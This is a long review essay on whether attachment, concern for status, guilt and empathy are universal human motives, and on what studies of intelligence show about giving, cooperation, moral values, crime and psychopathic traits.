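Attachment has the best evidence of the four, mostly from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's laboratory test, the Strange Situation. A parent and a child about a year old are in an unfamiliar room, and the parent leaves and returns twice. A secure child may cry but settles when the parent returns. An avoidant child turns away from the parent, and a resistant child clings but stays upset.

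Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg (1988), in *Cross-cultural Patterns of Attachment*, combined 32 samples totaling 1,990 children from eight countries. Secure attachment was the most common type in every country and in every sample but one. Avoidant children were relatively common in Western Europe, and resistant children in Israel and Japan. But the samples varied nearly one and a half times as much within countries as between them. Children in Tokyo, for example, were more like those in two of the American samples than those in Sapporo. The data included no samples from Africa, South America or Eastern Europe.

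A much larger review, *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), covers 20,720 parent-child pairs in more than 20 countries. It counts 51.6% of the children as secure, 14.7% as avoidant, 10.2% as resistant and 23.5% as disorganised, a category added later for children with no consistent way of dealing with the separation. The proportions were the same with fathers as with mothers, but differed between North America and other regions, including Asia and South America. Critics have objected that an unfamiliar laboratory room is a poor place to judge a relationship. In *Attachment histories and futures*, attachment researchers reply that children's behaviour there correlates with what observers see over long periods in natural settings.

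These percentages describe styles of attachment. The usual categories have no place for a child with no attachment, so the percentages cannot show how many such children there are. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) addressed this by also rating how fully each child had formed an attachment, from 1 (no attachment behaviour) to 5 (a clear pattern). The study tested 50 children who lived with their parents in Bucharest and 95 who lived in the city's institutions, most about two years old. The institutional children took the test with their favourite caregiver.

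All 50 children who lived with their parents scored 5, but only three of the 95 in institutions did. Nine of the children in institutions showed no attachment behaviour, and another 53 showed only a slight or passive preference for their caregiver. Much of this does not show up in the usual categories. Coders classified 18 of the institutional children as secure, but 14 of those 18 had ratings of 3 or lower.

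Among the institutional children, those who received better care had more fully developed attachments. After Zeanah and colleagues accounted for quality of care, a child's cognitive development was not significantly related to attachment. The children were not placed in institutions at random, so they may already have differed from other children. Still, the result suggests that nearly all children form attachments if they get ordinary care, and that many do not without it. The motive varies little among people partly because most of them received ordinary care as children.

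Some researchers reject the claim that attachment works the same way everywhere. *Universality claim of attachment theory* (2018) argues that the theory reflects the outlook of the Western middle class, in which an attentive adult follows the baby's lead. In many farming villages, caregivers believe they know what a baby needs without having to explore its state of mind, and people may think of attachment as a network of responsibilities. *The myth of universal sensitive responsiveness* (2018) also denies that sensitive care, as attachment theorists define it, is universal.

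These objections are mostly about what counts as good care and who should provide it. In *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared two hunter-gatherer groups, the !Xun of Namibia and the Baka of Cameroon, using more than 500 hours of observation of 40 young children. Mothers held their children about equally often, in 16% of the observed intervals among the !Xun and 17% among the Baka. Other people held them in 9% of intervals among the !Xun and 15% among the Baka. A child held more by other people may love more people, or different ones, but nothing in these figures suggests that the child loves nobody. *Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory* summarises an older review of studies from Africa, China, Israel, Japan and Indonesia. Every study found similar attachment behaviour, but the evidence that sensitive care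 produces secure attachment was weaker.

### Concern for status

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed a large body of research on whether people want status for its own sake. It defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, as distinct from power or money. The review found that people's self-esteem, well-being and health appear to depend on their status, and that people watch closely for changes in it and react strongly to losing it. Status mattered to people of different cultures, ages and personalities, and a need to belong did not seem to explain the results. However, most research of this kind comes from wealthy countries, so the review is stronger evidence that the motive is common than that it is universal.

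Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) questioned 899 people in 15 small communities around the world for *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*. Some participants rated how ashamed they would feel if they did various things, such as stealing, and others in the same community rated how badly they would think of somebody who did them. The two sets of ratings matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.84. People in all these places evidently know what would lower them in their neighbours' eyes. The ratings are weaker evidence that they care, because a person who felt no shame but knew the local rules could give the same answers. But it would be strange if so many communities had such detailed ideas about what is shameful and hardly anybody felt shame.

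### Guilt

Shame and guilt are easy to confuse, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. A woman who breaks a borrowed vase may feel shame at what the owner will think of her, which belongs under concern for status. She feels guilt if breaking it bothers her even though the owner will never find out.

Some languages have no separate word for guilt. The Rarámuri of northern Mexico, for example, use one word for both guilt and shame. In *Emotion Without a Word*, Breugelmans and Poortinga (2006) found that the Rarámuri still distinguished most of the reactions that go with guilt from those that go with shame. People can evidently feel guilt without having a separate word for it. But the study covers only one society and relies on what people reported about their feelings.

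Young children show something like guilt too. In *Guilt in Young Children*, Kochanska, Gross and colleagues (2002) led American children to believe they had damaged a valuable object, first when the children were nearly two and again when they were older. Many looked away, tensed up or seemed upset, but an observer cannot easily tell whether a two-year-old regrets the damage or fears the adult's reaction.

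Guilt has the weakest evidence of the four motives. Researchers have compared it directly in far fewer societies than attachment or shame, and they have no test for it as good as watching how a toddler reacts when a parent returns. Guilt is distinctive because people feel it even when nobody else knows, which also makes it hard to observe.

### Empathy

Children act on other people's needs very early. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken and Tomasello had an adult struggle with simple tasks, such as reaching for a dropped object, in front of 24 children aged 18 months, and 22 of them helped at least once. But a child could help without feeling concern for the adult, perhaps because they enjoy joining in. In *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler studied a small sample and saw signs of concern for a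 distressed person before the age of one, while attempts to help became common only in the second year.

One famous result about younger infants has failed to replicate. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet-like character trying to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants could reach for either one, 26 out of 28 chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that babies are born with the beginnings of a moral sense. Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, with 567 infants in the final analysis. Only 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

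The failure counts against a preference for helpers in the first year, at least in this test. It does not count directly against empathy, since an infant could feel for a crying sister without caring which wooden shape had helped another. But it is a reason to rely less on striking findings from small groups of infants, including those on early concern.

Twin studies show that people differ in empathy and that genes explain part of the difference. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are probably involved. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* reports that parents' ratings of their twins' empathy correlated at 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a rough heritability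 of 66%. The paper's fuller model gives 59%, with an interval from 39% to 79%.

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined many such studies and put heritability at 48.3% for sharing other people's emotions and 26.9% for understanding them. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* reports that an earlier meta-analysis put the heritability of empathy in general at 35%. *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition* (Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of heritability in how well 344 seven-year-old twins identified emotions from faces and voices. Genes thus seem to matter more for whether other people's distress affects someone than for whether they can recognise it. Being affected by it is much closer to the motive at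 issue here.

Geneticists can also look for the genes directly. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* compared the DNA of 46,861 people with their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants accounted for about 11% of the variation, and no single variant passed the threshold for significance. The figure is lower than in twin studies partly because the method misses rare variants. Tooby and Cosmides would expect many small influences if genes adjust the strength of a shared mechanism, but this pattern doesn't prove that there is one. Women scored 0.65 of a standard deviation higher than men on average. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 68% of the time.

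These figures do not show how large the differences in empathy are. If everyone in a country were between 170.0 and 170.1 centimetres tall, height could still have a heritability of 90%. Twin studies establish that *S*, the strength of the social motives in the earlier model, varies between people. But the questionnaires have no true zero, so the studies do not establish whether the least empathetic tenth of the population has half as much empathy as the average person or nine-tenths as much.

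### Does a shared capacity tell us anything?

A sceptic could say that this makes the claim of universality empty. Even if everyone has the capacity for pity, one person may feel a great deal of it and another hardly any, and a few people with a damaged mechanism may feel none. From knowing that someone is human, we could then conclude only that their pity is somewhere between zero and an unknown maximum.

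This is a good objection to using universality to predict what a particular person will do, but a weaker one to the four-step argument, which depends on whether a person has a motive at all. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a working liver cannot say how well he will tolerate a drug, but she knows that data from other people with livers are more relevant to him than to someone without one. The objection does show that we shouldn't treat the strength of empathy as fixed just because everyone has it. If a trace of empathy has almost no influence on conduct, a person with a trace may behave much like a person with none.

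People also differ in whom they care about. In *Perceptions of Social Responsibilities in India and in the United States* (1990), Miller, Bersoff and Harwood asked Hindu Indians and Americans about people who failed to help their own child, a friend or a stranger. Indians usually saw a duty to help, even when the need was small. Americans agreed when a life was at stake, but were more likely than Indians to see helping a friend or a stranger with a minor problem as a personal choice. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Helping Strangers* (2001), Levine, Norenzayan and Philbrick tested whether passers-by in 23 large cities would help a stranger, for example by dropping a pen in the street or posing as a blind person at a crossing. Passers-by helped 93% of the time in Rio de Janeiro and 40% in Kuala Lumpur. Customs about approaching strangers also vary, so the gap may not reflect a difference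 in empathy, but it shows how much the treatment of outsiders can differ among people who presumably all love their families.

The same person can have strong social motives towards some people and very weak ones towards others. A clever official may use his intelligence both to get his daughter into a good school and to cheat villagers he has never met. Researchers could therefore test whether more intelligent people treat strangers and enemies better, as well as friends. Ordinary personality scores do not allow this comparison. But weak concern for one person is not the same as having no social motives, since a man who feels nothing for a stranger may still treat him well because his wife would be ashamed of him if he didn't.

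### How much of the first premise survives?

The first premise holds if it means only that nearly everyone has these motives to some degree. Nearly everyone who grows up with ordinary care has attachments, and there is weaker evidence that nearly everyone also cares about status and feels empathy. Guilt is the least certain, but the argument doesn't need it, because a mind that lacked only the other three motives would still differ from almost everyone in the studies. The premise is false if it means that everyone has these motives to the same degree or towards the same people. Studies that measure intelligence and conduct but not the motives therefore leave these differences unexamined.

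## What do studies of intelligence and morality find, and whom do they compare?

Nearly every young man in Sweden used to take an intelligence test for the army. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, the economists Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked the scores of about 1.2 million of these men to official records of what they did decades later. Men with higher scores were more likely to give to charity, vote and own an eco-friendly car. But the records do not cover empathy, guilt, concern for status or attachment.

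### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

The men took the test at 18 or 19, between 1969 and 1997. It covered logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. A good score led to a more attractive post, so they had a reason to try. More than 90% of the men born each year took part, and the army exempted only those with severe disabilities. The sample is therefore close to the whole male population of that generation, including any men with weak social motives.

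Elinder and Erixson counted a man as a donor if he made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Charities reported these gifts to the tax agency, so a man did not need to understand tax forms to be counted. The voting records came from the 2009 election to the European Parliament, in which fewer than half of Swedish voters took part. A car counted as eco-friendly if it ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. Elinder and Erixson accept that people also have selfish reasons for some of these acts.

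In Elinder and Erixson's working paper, each extra standard deviation of intelligence (about 15 IQ points) among men was associated with a 41% higher probability of giving, 30% of voting and 14% of having an eco-friendly car. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the published figures as 40%, 31% and 14%. These are relative increases, and since about 17% of the men gave, the 41% amounts to 7.1 percentage points. Still, men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. Among the roughly 3,200 women who had volunteered for the same test, those with higher scores also gave and voted more, but were not clearly more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

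Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, asked 662 people how much money they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had recently volunteered. IQ had almost no correlation with either (0.01 and −0.06). People may misremember or exaggerate what they gave, so the Swedish records are better evidence about donations. But those records don't cover volunteering, and Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may volunteer just as much or more.

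### What comparing twins can and cannot remove

More intelligent men tend to have more intelligent parents, who may also bring up their sons to give and vote. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared male twins with each other. Across the 5,890 pairs in the working paper, an extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with increases of 26% for giving, 11% for voting and 13% for cars. The link with cars was only barely statistically significant, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that it is no longer significant in the published version, which uses 5,786 pairs. Overall, shared background seems to explain about half of the original link.

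Twins have the same parents and usually the same home and school, so these cannot explain why one gives more than the other. But both twins almost certainly have the social motives. Even if Erik scores higher on an intelligence test than his twin Nils and gives more to famine relief, both men probably feel sorry for starving children. Comparing them helps to show what extra intelligence does in a man who has that feeling, though Erik may also give more because he feels more pity.

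Elinder and Erixson then adjusted the twin estimates for income, education, marriage and children. In the working paper, the estimates hardly changed. In the published version, education explains part of the link and income does not, but most of the link remains. They call the rest a direct link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour, meaning only that these factors explain little of it. If intelligent men give more because they picture a refugee's life more vividly and feel more for him, that still counts as a direct effect, because nobody measured what they felt.

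The army recorded one measure of personality, a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Once Elinder and Erixson accounted for intelligence and family, this rating had no relation to any of the three behaviours. But the rating measured fitness for military service, and a persistent, responsible man can still be cold. The economists wrote that they would have liked data on empathy, which Swedish registers and surveys could not readily provide.

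Elinder and Erixson came closest with a survey of 581 of the men. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves, on average, 0.15 of a standard deviation more altruistic. Their agreement with the respondents did not allow them to link these answers to the records of giving, voting and cars, so they could not test whether altruism explained why more intelligent men gave more.

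### Does empathy explain the link?

In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), psychologists in China, gave 518 students a test of abstract reasoning and questionnaires about empathy, helpful behaviour and how much being moral mattered to them. The students came from two colleges, according to Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*. Students with higher test scores reported more helpful behaviour. They also tended to report more empathic concern (feeling for another person's distress), seeing things more from other people's perspective, and a stronger wish to be a moral person. These three differences could explain the link between intelligence and helpful behaviour.

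Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, used similar tests with 759 students, who took part for course credit. Intelligence correlated 0.29 with self-reported prosocial behaviour and 0.30 with empathy. To estimate how much of the first correlation ran through empathy, they multiplied two numbers:

- Each extra reasoning puzzle that a student solved went with 0.56 more points on the empathy scale.
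- Among students of equal intelligence, each extra point of empathy went with 0.39 more points on the prosocial scale.

The path through empathy is 0.56 × 0.39, or about 0.22 points per puzzle. This is about 29% of the total association of 0.75 points per puzzle.

This fits the four-step argument well, because a mind without empathy could not benefit from intelligence in this way.

The evidence for mediation is weak, however, because the students answered all the questions at about the same time. Helping people may make students more empathetic, rather than the reverse, and the same correlations fit that account almost equally well. In that model, prosocial behaviour mediates about 27% of the association between intelligence and empathy. Students who like to think well of themselves may also exaggerate both their empathy and their good deeds.

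The other 71% also doesn't show what intelligence does without social motives. Guo and colleagues did not measure guilt, concern for status or attachment. Their prosocial scale asked, for example, whether students had supported family members who were feeling down, and most people who do that love their families. The empathy questionnaire was also imprecise, which tends to make a mediator look less important than it is. But students also scored higher on it for getting absorbed in novels and for understanding other people's views, so part of the 29% may not reflect concern for anybody. And if the motives act as a moderator that everyone shares, a mediation analysis will miss them.

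The 2023 study also found that the link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour can change direction among ordinary students. Guo and colleagues expected mindfulness, a tendency to attend to the present moment and accept it, to strengthen the link, but they found the opposite. Each extra puzzle solved went with 0.67 more points of prosocial behaviour in students one standard deviation below average in mindfulness, and 0.29 fewer in students one standard deviation above. The negative slope needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper reports a *p* value below 0.001 for it, but the *t* value of −2.20 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.03 in a sample this size.

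The traits that go with intelligence can also depend on circumstances. More intelligent people tend to trust others more, but the link is only about half as strong among people who grew up with disadvantages, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit*. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that the link is also much weaker in lower-income countries. Trusting people is different from treating them well, but these results are a reason to be careful about assuming that a link found in one group of humans is equally strong even in another.

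### Cooperation in games

Laboratory games let researchers watch people make choices with real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both players get €20 if they cooperate and €10 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets €28 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

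Studies of intelligence and prosocial behavior have conflicting results. In Kanazawa and Fontaine's (2013) *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, played once with an anonymous partner. Of those with above-median scores on an intelligence test, 37% cooperated, compared with 53% of the rest. The sample was small, and almost everyone in it was highly intelligent. Kanazawa and Fontaine also describe a study of Chinese schoolchildren by Han and colleagues, in which the more intelligent children were no more generous than their classmates in three simple games but behaved more prosocially in a complicated game where players swapped roles.

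*Social preferences and cognitive reflection* describes the evidence from the dictator game as far from unanimous. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that students with better maths scores on a college entrance test gave more, but those with better college grades tended to give less.

More intelligent players have usually been better at cooperating when they meet the same partner repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups with higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar, and the more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The more intelligent players may not have started out any kinder. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), a close replication of a later study by the same researchers,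 found no relation between intelligence and cooperation in the first round. The more intelligent players were more likely to cooperate on condition that their partner did, and they made fewer mistakes carrying out their strategy.

In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017) had 162 Spanish students play ten single-round games with changing partners, then three longer games, each lasting ten rounds with the same partner. Students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less in the single-round games and more in the first longer game. Reasoning scores made no clear difference in the other two.

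In several one-shot games, where nobody can reward or punish a player later, more intelligent people are no more cooperative than others, and sometimes less. Self-interest therefore probably explains much of the cooperation in repeated games. It explains the Swedish donations less well, because even donors who gave enough to qualify for a tax refund got back only a quarter of their money, and men's donations did not cluster at the qualifying minimum. Perhaps people treat a game against an anonymous student as a puzzle with a right answer, but don't think of famine that way.

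Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent.

Of these studies, the Spanish experiment comes closest to testing whether the effect of intelligence depends on social motives. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues first had the students play the dictator game, then grouped them by generosity as well as reasoning. The more generous students had given a stranger about €4 out of €10 on average, and the less generous about 45 cents. In the one-shot games, the more generous students cooperated more, but the effect of intelligence was similar in both groups. The estimates imply that a high reasoning score cut the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating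 divided by the chance of defecting) by about 78% among the less generous students and 75% among the more generous.

This counts somewhat against the second premise, that the effect of intelligence may depend on the social motives. But each group had only 32 to 46 students, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. Also, a student who gives a stranger almost none of her €10 may still be devoted to her sister.

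### Moral values

Researchers also ask people how much they care about moral values. In *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) tested 1,320 adults in two studies. People who scored higher on cognitive ability attached less importance to all six values on the questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity (GOOD, *Smarter people tend to care less about moral values*).

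*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on a much larger Australian study of more than 15,000 adults. Those with higher intelligence were more likely to value benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. These results agree with the smaller study's on tradition and authority but seem to conflict with them on kindness. The two sets of results could both be true if more intelligent people agree less strongly with moral statements in general but still put kindness ahead of obedience.

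We can't learn much about the social motives from either study. A man may give loyalty a low score on a questionnaire and still visit his father every weekend. We also don't know whether intelligence weakened the British participants' moral convictions. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* points out that people without strong moral intuitions may be drawn to intellectual pursuits. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* that children with higher intelligence tend to hold more socially progressive views as adults, but that this depends heavily on whether they go to college.

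### Could people without the motives have affected the results?

None of these researchers set out to recruit people without social motives, but some may have taken part by chance. Suppose that one person in a hundred has none of the four, which is probably far too many. The samples would then contain roughly these numbers of them:

| Study | Participants | Social motives measured | Expected number without the motives |
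|---|---|---|---|
| Elinder and Erixson | 1,265,135 Swedish men | None, except self-rated altruism in a separate survey | 12,650 |
| Guo and colleagues (2019) | 518 Chinese students | Empathy | 5 |
| Guo and colleagues (2023) | 759 Chinese students | Empathy | 8 |
| Erceg and colleagues | 662 people | None | 7 |
| Kanazawa and Fontaine | 68 people, mostly students in London | None | 1 at most |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | 162 Spanish students | Generosity to a stranger | 2 |
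| Zakharin and Bates | 1,320 British adults | None, only stated values | 13 |

The numbers for students may be too high even on this assumption, because someone with no concern for others might be less likely to reach university or volunteer for a study. In most of the samples, the few people without the motives could hardly have changed the result.

The Swedish sample would include thousands of men who lack these social motives, but they would make little difference to the average. Suppose they were 1% of the sample, and an extra standard deviation of intelligence made them 7.2 percentage points less likely to give and everyone else 7.2 points more likely. If both groups had the same spread of intelligence, the overall increase would be (0.99 × 7.2) − (0.01 × 7.2), or about 7.1 points, which is what Elinder and Erixson found. An increase of 7.1 points in both groups would produce the same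 result. Even a sample this large could distinguish these possibilities only if researchers knew which men lacked the motives.

### Crime

People with weak social motives could matter more in studies of crime, because they may commit a large share of it. Elinder and Erixson note that several studies have found that less intelligent people are more likely to commit crimes. One of these, by Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), used scores from the same Swedish army test. Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that less intelligent men may not fully understand what the police and courts will do to them. If so, intelligence should deter even a man with no conscience from crimes he expects to be caught for, though it may also make him better at committing the ones he expects to get away with.

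An average across all men could hide an opposite effect in the few who have no social motives. Suppose that an extra standard deviation of intelligence lowers the chance of a serious crime by 1 percentage point in 99% of men, and raises it by 10 points in the 1% who have no social motives. The average would still show a drop of about 0.9 points. To detect the increase in the small group, researchers would have to measure social motives as well as intelligence, or deliberately recruit people with strong psychopathic traits.

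## What does intelligence do in people whose social motives are weak or damaged?

Psychologists have tested the intelligence of prisoners, students and delinquent teenagers, and compared those with stronger and weaker psychopathic traits (callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct). Neurologists have tested people who lost some of their guilt or empathy through brain damage. Many of these people have weaker social motives than ordinary volunteers, though nobody has shown that any of them lacks all four motives. Studying them may show whether intelligence works differently when these motives are weaker.

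### What the scales measure

Psychologists usually assess offenders with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads his files and scores 20 items from 0 (not present) to 2 (definitely present), so the highest possible total is 40. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, group 18 of the items into four facets:

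- Interpersonal: superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation
- Affective: lack of remorse or guilt, shallow emotions, callousness or lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility
- Lifestyle: need for stimulation, living off other people, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility
- Antisocial: poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaches of conditional release, many kinds of crime

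Only the affective facet deals directly with empathy and guilt, so the total score is a poor measure of either. An impulsive man with a long criminal record who lives off his girlfriend could score 20 points on the lifestyle and antisocial facets alone and still feel guilty about what he did to his victims. His total would be above the average of 17.7 in González Moraga and colleagues' sample of violent offenders.

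The checklist also counts antisocial acts, so the claim that psychopathy predicts crime is partly circular. In the same sample, the antisocial facet correlated 0.51 with a history of aggressive and antisocial behaviour, while the affective facet correlated only 0.18. A study that reports only total scores may therefore reveal more about habitual offenders than about people who feel no guilt.

Researchers who study students tend to use questionnaires. *Psychopathy* (Watts, Salekin and colleagues, 2016) used one with separate scores for fearless dominance (boldness and calm under stress), self-centred impulsivity, and coldheartedness. The coldheartedness score covers lack of empathy, remorse and love, so it relates to three of the four social motives.

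The fourth motive, concern for status, may be strong in a psychopathic person. Grandiosity raises a person's score on Hare's checklist, and a man who thinks himself superior may badly want other people to agree. He may behave well in public to win their admiration, which a mind with no social motives would not want.

### Are callous people more intelligent?

Whether intelligent people tend to be callous is a separate question from what intelligence does in a callous person. Even if intelligent people are no more callous than others, intelligence could help a callous person do more harm, as wealth can.

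The idea of the brilliant psychopath owes much to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who listed good "intelligence" among the marks of psychopathy in 1941. He may have written mainly about his most striking patients. Watts and colleagues describe a study in which people watched short excerpts from interviews with prisoners. The viewers tended to think that the prisoners who seemed more psychopathic were also more intelligent, perhaps because glib talkers can sound clever. But their guesses about intelligence had almost no relation to the prisoners' scores on formal measures of psychopathy.

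Test scores don't support Cleckley. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) pooled the results of many earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy, so either trait accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the other. The correlation with intelligence was −0.13 for both antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed largely from conduct, and conduct disorder, a related diagnosis in children.

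The overall figure combines two opposite links. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same meta-analysis found correlations with intelligence of 0.14 for the interpersonal facet and −0.16 for the affective facet. More intelligent people were slightly more likely to charm and manipulate others and slightly less likely to be callous. These figures come from only six to twelve estimates per facet.

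The correlation of −0.16 between intelligence and callousness is weak enough that many people are both intelligent and callous. If both traits follow bell curves, about 44% of people who are one standard deviation above average in intelligence are more callous than the average person. If the traits were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, covers psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, strategic readiness to manipulate people). It found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three, except for a small negative correlation with the part of psychopathy that combines the lifestyle and antisocial facets. In the other meta-analysis, the affective facet had the clearest negative link. The results may differ because researchers often merge the affective facet, which had a correlation of −0.16,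 with the interpersonal facet, which had one of 0.14, and the two would mostly cancel out.

Nearly all of these studies measured intelligence and psychopathic traits at the same time. Kavish and colleagues instead used a study that had followed 411 boys from a white working-class area of London since the age of eight. The boys took tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning at eight, and 292 had complete data on psychopathic traits at 48. Those who had scored lower were somewhat more callous and antisocial forty years later, with standardised effects between −0.17 and −0.27. Childhood intelligence had no clear relation to charm and manipulation.

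A man's callousness at 48 cannot have lowered his test score at eight. He may already have been callous as a child, though, and callous children may pay less attention to teachers and tests. The fathers' occupations did not explain the link between test scores and later callousness, but other features of the boys' homes might.

These results agree with the Chinese student surveys, in which more intelligent students reported more empathy. Intelligence may strengthen empathy a little, or the same good fortune may promote both. The link is much too weak for intelligence to guarantee empathy, even in human beings. It also doesn't show how the callous minority of intelligent people use their intelligence.

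### Does intelligence make callous people behave better or worse?

In 1982 the psychologist Heilbrun proposed that intelligence makes psychopathic people less likely to behave antisocially, and especially to commit violent crimes. But intelligence might also make them more dangerous.

Early tests gave conflicting results. Watts and colleagues mention one in which more intelligent psychopathic child molesters were less likely to commit another sexual offence, and another that found no protective effect. In 2014, Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg published a much larger study of young American offenders, which Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarises. Watts and colleagues tested students, González Moraga and colleagues tested prisoners in Sweden, and Etzler, Rettenberger and Rohrmann tested prisoners and other people in Germany in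 *A Moderated Mediation Analysis to Further Examine the Role of Verbal Intelligence* (2023).

| Study | Participants | Measure of conduct | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues | 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix | Offences they admitted, at the start and 36 and 84 months later | Most offending where psychopathic traits and IQ were both relatively high, but not in every comparison |
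| Watts and colleagues | 1,257 students in the southeastern United States | Trouble with the law, and self-reported antisocial and prosocial acts | Mostly no interaction; a few in each direction, typically explaining under 1% of the variance |
| González Moraga and colleagues | 269 violent offenders in Sweden, aged 18 to 25 | Lifetime aggressive and antisocial behaviour, from interviews and files | No interaction with the affective facet; a small one with the interpersonal facet |
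| Etzler and colleagues | 305 people, 172 of them in German prisons | Antisocial acts and convictions | More antisocial acts with stronger psychopathic traits; better evasion of detection with higher verbal intelligence |

Hampton and colleagues' results are the best evidence that intelligence can make matters worse. At the first interview, teenage offenders with stronger psychopathic traits reported more crime at every level of IQ, but the difference was larger among those with relatively high IQs. This held for both aggressive offences and offences that brought in money. Among the most psychopathic teenagers, the brighter ones reported more crime.

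The pattern was less regular later on. After 36 months it appeared only for crimes that brought in money. After 84 months it appeared only for aggressive crimes, and only with the impulsive and antisocial part of psychopathy. The link with theft had disappeared by then, although we might expect it to outlast the link with assault if intelligence helped callous teenagers to profit from crime. Some of these later results may be due to chance.

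The results at the first interview also have a weakness, because the assessors rated psychopathic traits partly from the teenagers' files, and a long criminal history could raise both the rating and the number of offences. Hampton and colleagues analysed the interpersonal and affective traits together, so the results do not show whether the brighter offenders lacked empathy or were simply good at manipulating people.

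All the participants had also been arrested for serious offences, which could distort the comparison. Suppose the police catch a less intelligent boy after three offences and a more intelligent one after ten. Among arrested boys, the more intelligent ones will then have committed more crimes, even if intelligent boys in the city as a whole commit fewer. This would matter most among boys who keep offending until the police catch them, so it could produce part of the interaction.

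Watts and colleagues avoided this problem by studying students, but few of the students had done anything serious, and they averaged only 0.12 arrests each. Among bold, fearless students, the more intelligent ones had less trouble with the law, but higher intelligence was associated with more antisocial behaviour in students with a strongly antisocial history. Neither group is defined by a lack of empathy, and a fearless student may be very kind.

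The coldheartedness results matter more here. The link between intelligence and prosocial acts, such as returning borrowed things or driving carefully around cyclists, was different in coldhearted students. These acts are especially informative because fear of prison is unlikely to explain them. The paper describes the interaction in two incompatible ways. In the results section, higher intelligence weakens the link between psychopathy and bad behaviour, but in the discussion it is associated with less prosocial behaviour. The published coefficients are rounded to 0.00, so they don't show which description is right.

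With so many scores, chance is a serious possible explanation for the results. If Watts and colleagues tested every combination of their eight psychopathy scores, ten intelligence measures and three conduct measures, they ran 240 tests. About 12 of those would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if intelligence and psychopathy never interacted. The researchers also call for replication.

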